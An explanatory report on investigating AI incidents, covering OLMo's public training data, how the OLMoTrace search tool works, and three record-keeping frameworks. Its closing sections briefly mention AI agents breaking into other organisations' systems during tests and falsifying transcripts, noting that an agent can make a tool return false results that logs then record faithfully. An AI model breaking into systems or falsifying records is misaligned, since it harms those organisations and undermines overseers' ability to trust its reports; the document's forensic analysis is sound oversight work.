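The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly everything it uses to build its OLMo models. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of the third generation, promises access to "every training stage, checkpoint, and dataset". Ai2 (2025) reports that it has released the entire main dataset, which contains 5.9 trillion tokens. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, adds that the models come with training code, training logs and a detailed technical report.

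Outsiders can study OLMo's training history, which only the developer can do with most other models. Goodfire relied on this access when it retrained OLMo 2 from an intermediate checkpoint.

OLMo may also become a useful test of what happens when a model's builders leave. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and other researchers who helped build models. The fund that supported Ai2 was moving from general annual support to funding individual proposals, and people familiar with the plans expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's work and mission had not changed. Ai2 released new training software for the OLMo family in October 2026, so work on the models continues.

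OLMo's data and checkpoints remained public after the departures, and anyone can copy them in case Ai2 stops hosting them. The public files are less likely to include the ideas the researchers discussed and rejected. Nobody appears to have tested how well a newcomer can explain OLMo's behaviour without asking the people who left.

### How OLMoTrace searches the training text

Published training data is of little use to an investigator who cannot search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

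The tool is fast because most of the work happens in advance. A program lists every position in the training text and sorts the positions by the words that follow, much like dictionary entries, so identical phrases end up next to one another. To find a phrase, the computer looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 42 halvings reduce 4.6 trillion positions to one.

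When a user asks about an answer, OLMoTrace first finds the longest passages in it that match the training text exactly. It ignores passages that run from one sentence into the next or start partway through a word. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's token count, so a 458-token answer gives 23 passages. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges duplicates, and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

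Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. It took 4.46 seconds on average on one machine with ordinary processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. A human expert rated the documents that an early version returned on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document for each conversation averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

### Why a match is not a cause

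Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace finds as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents, or put the same words together without relying on any document that contains them. The real cause may also share no words with the answer. Such a search on ChatGPT's remarks about goblins would probably have found fairy tales and fantasy novels, but OpenAI's investigation pointed to a reward for a playful style.

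Retraining the model without the document, as Goodfire did with groups of examples, would be a better test. Liu and colleagues did not estimate each document's influence because they think existing methods need too much compute for trillions of tokens.

Failing to find a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which interrupted the matching text. On excerpts of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method for how high it ranked the true source. It did better than the rival on excerpts of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

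The tool is especially useful for a late investigation because it doesn't need the model. An investigator with a saved answer and the full training data could build the index and run the search years after the company had deleted the weights. The developer of a closed model could do this privately if it kept the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that searches can expose personal information and copyrighted text.

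### Three frameworks for what to keep

These tools help a company keep records but don't determine which records it needs. Three frameworks address that question. Ezell and colleagues list what developers and deployers should store so that others can explain an incident involving an AI agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise evidence by how much of the system an investigator can access. Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines for monitoring a system after launch, along with a form for reporting incidents.

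| | Ezell and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records to keep | Inputs and outputs of every component, system documents, change logs, details of tools | With full access, weights, data and checkpoints; with partial access, logs, prompts, settings and document stores; otherwise, conversations, times and version numbers | Inputs, outputs, versions and settings; dated changes; outside reports; measures of harm |
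| Tampering | Nothing | Hash and sign the evidence, and record who handles it | Use logs that reveal unauthorised changes, and control who can open them |
| Organisational changes | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Record changes to safeguards, procedures and oversight |
| Staff departure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model retirement | Investigators may need the original version, but no rule for keeping it | A warning that the provider may retire the model before the inquiry | Monitoring until the company withdraws the system, but no rule for keeping the model |

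Ezell and colleagues give the most useful list of what a company that runs agents should record. They would keep separate logs for the model, the filters and the other software, so that an investigator can see which part failed. They also want a record of each tool's errors and its state before, during and after the agent used it. In the refund case, those records would show whether the lookup tool had failed to return purchase dates. They propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. For riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases, the company would keep the logs longer from the start. The longer period matters most for incidents that go unnoticed for months, because nobody would know to ask for an extension in time.

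Dehghantanha and Homayoun are more helpful to a company that depends on someone else's model. Under their approach, the company should copy whatever is about to change, record hashes and times, and ask the provider for its evidence early. The investigator's report should state how confident they are in each finding and what they could not examine. But hashing protects evidence only from the moment somebody collects it, so it won't reveal whether an employee or an agent altered a log before then.

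Of the three frameworks, only the one from Sidhu and colleagues covers organisational changes in any detail. A company following it would record who approved a deployment and when safeguards or oversight changed. Handing a model to a new team might count as a change in oversight, but one engineer leaving probably would not. The reporting form also lets people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which would help anyone reconstructing an old incident from incomplete records.

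None of the three includes instructions for a company to interview people before they leave or to keep a list of who built what. METR's proposal for outside investigations includes interviews with staff, but some staff may have left by then.

### Cost and volume

Hashing and signing a model take little time. A computer that hashes half a gigabyte per second would take about 16 minutes to hash a 470-gigabyte model, and it can divide the work among several processors.

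Ezell and colleagues cite storage costs as one reason companies delete logs early, but this is a weak reason for deleting plain text. If a company runs an agent a million times a day and each run produces 10,000 tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, the logs take up 40 gigabytes a day. That is about 15 terabytes a year, less than half the storage that OLMoTrace uses. Saving the state of every tool takes much more space. If each run also needed a one-gigabyte copy of the agent's files, the company would have to store 1,000 terabytes a day. To reduce this, it could save only the files that had changed, or make full copies only for risky tasks.

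Reading the logs is expensive too. A year of those runs would contain 3.65 trillion tokens. AI analysts could read them in just over six days at the 400 million tokens a minute that OpenAI allowed METR's team. This would cost $3.65 million at one dollar per million tokens. A text search that first ruled out 98% of the runs, as Anthropic's did, would reduce the cost to about $73,000, but the investigators would have to know what to search for.

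Sidhu and colleagues are more concerned about the people who have to respond to alerts. A sensitive monitor produces many false alarms, and staff may stop taking its alerts seriously. In their guidelines, they recommend merging duplicates and dealing with the most serious alerts first, without hiding any severe or unfamiliar ones. They also acknowledge that tracing an incident conflicts with protecting privacy, because a company should record enough to reconstruct events but collect only the personal data it strictly needs. They leave each company to find the balance and do not recommend a retention period.

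### Whether anyone has tried them

No published source shows that anyone has used any of the three frameworks in a real investigation. Ezell and colleagues applied theirs to EchoLeak using only public information, and the exercise mainly showed what information was missing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun used an invented case, and Sidhu and colleagues describe their guidelines and form as starting points.

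Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, while several others made only general commitments. The survey could not show what the companies do in practice, and a developer may keep much better records than its policy mentions.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a rough test of these proposals, because METR's team recorded what evidence it lacked. Ezell and colleagues call for timestamps on logs, which could have spared the team from estimating when the agents acted. Sidhu and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, but these would not have exposed every falsified transcript, because an agent can make a tool return a false result, which the log then records accurately.

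The monitoring guidelines cover only systems in live use, so they would not have applied to that incident anyway. OpenAI's agents were being tested, as were the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies record changes to safeguards and procedures, but this decision changed neither. None of the three frameworks clearly requires anyone to write down the reasons for a decision like that.
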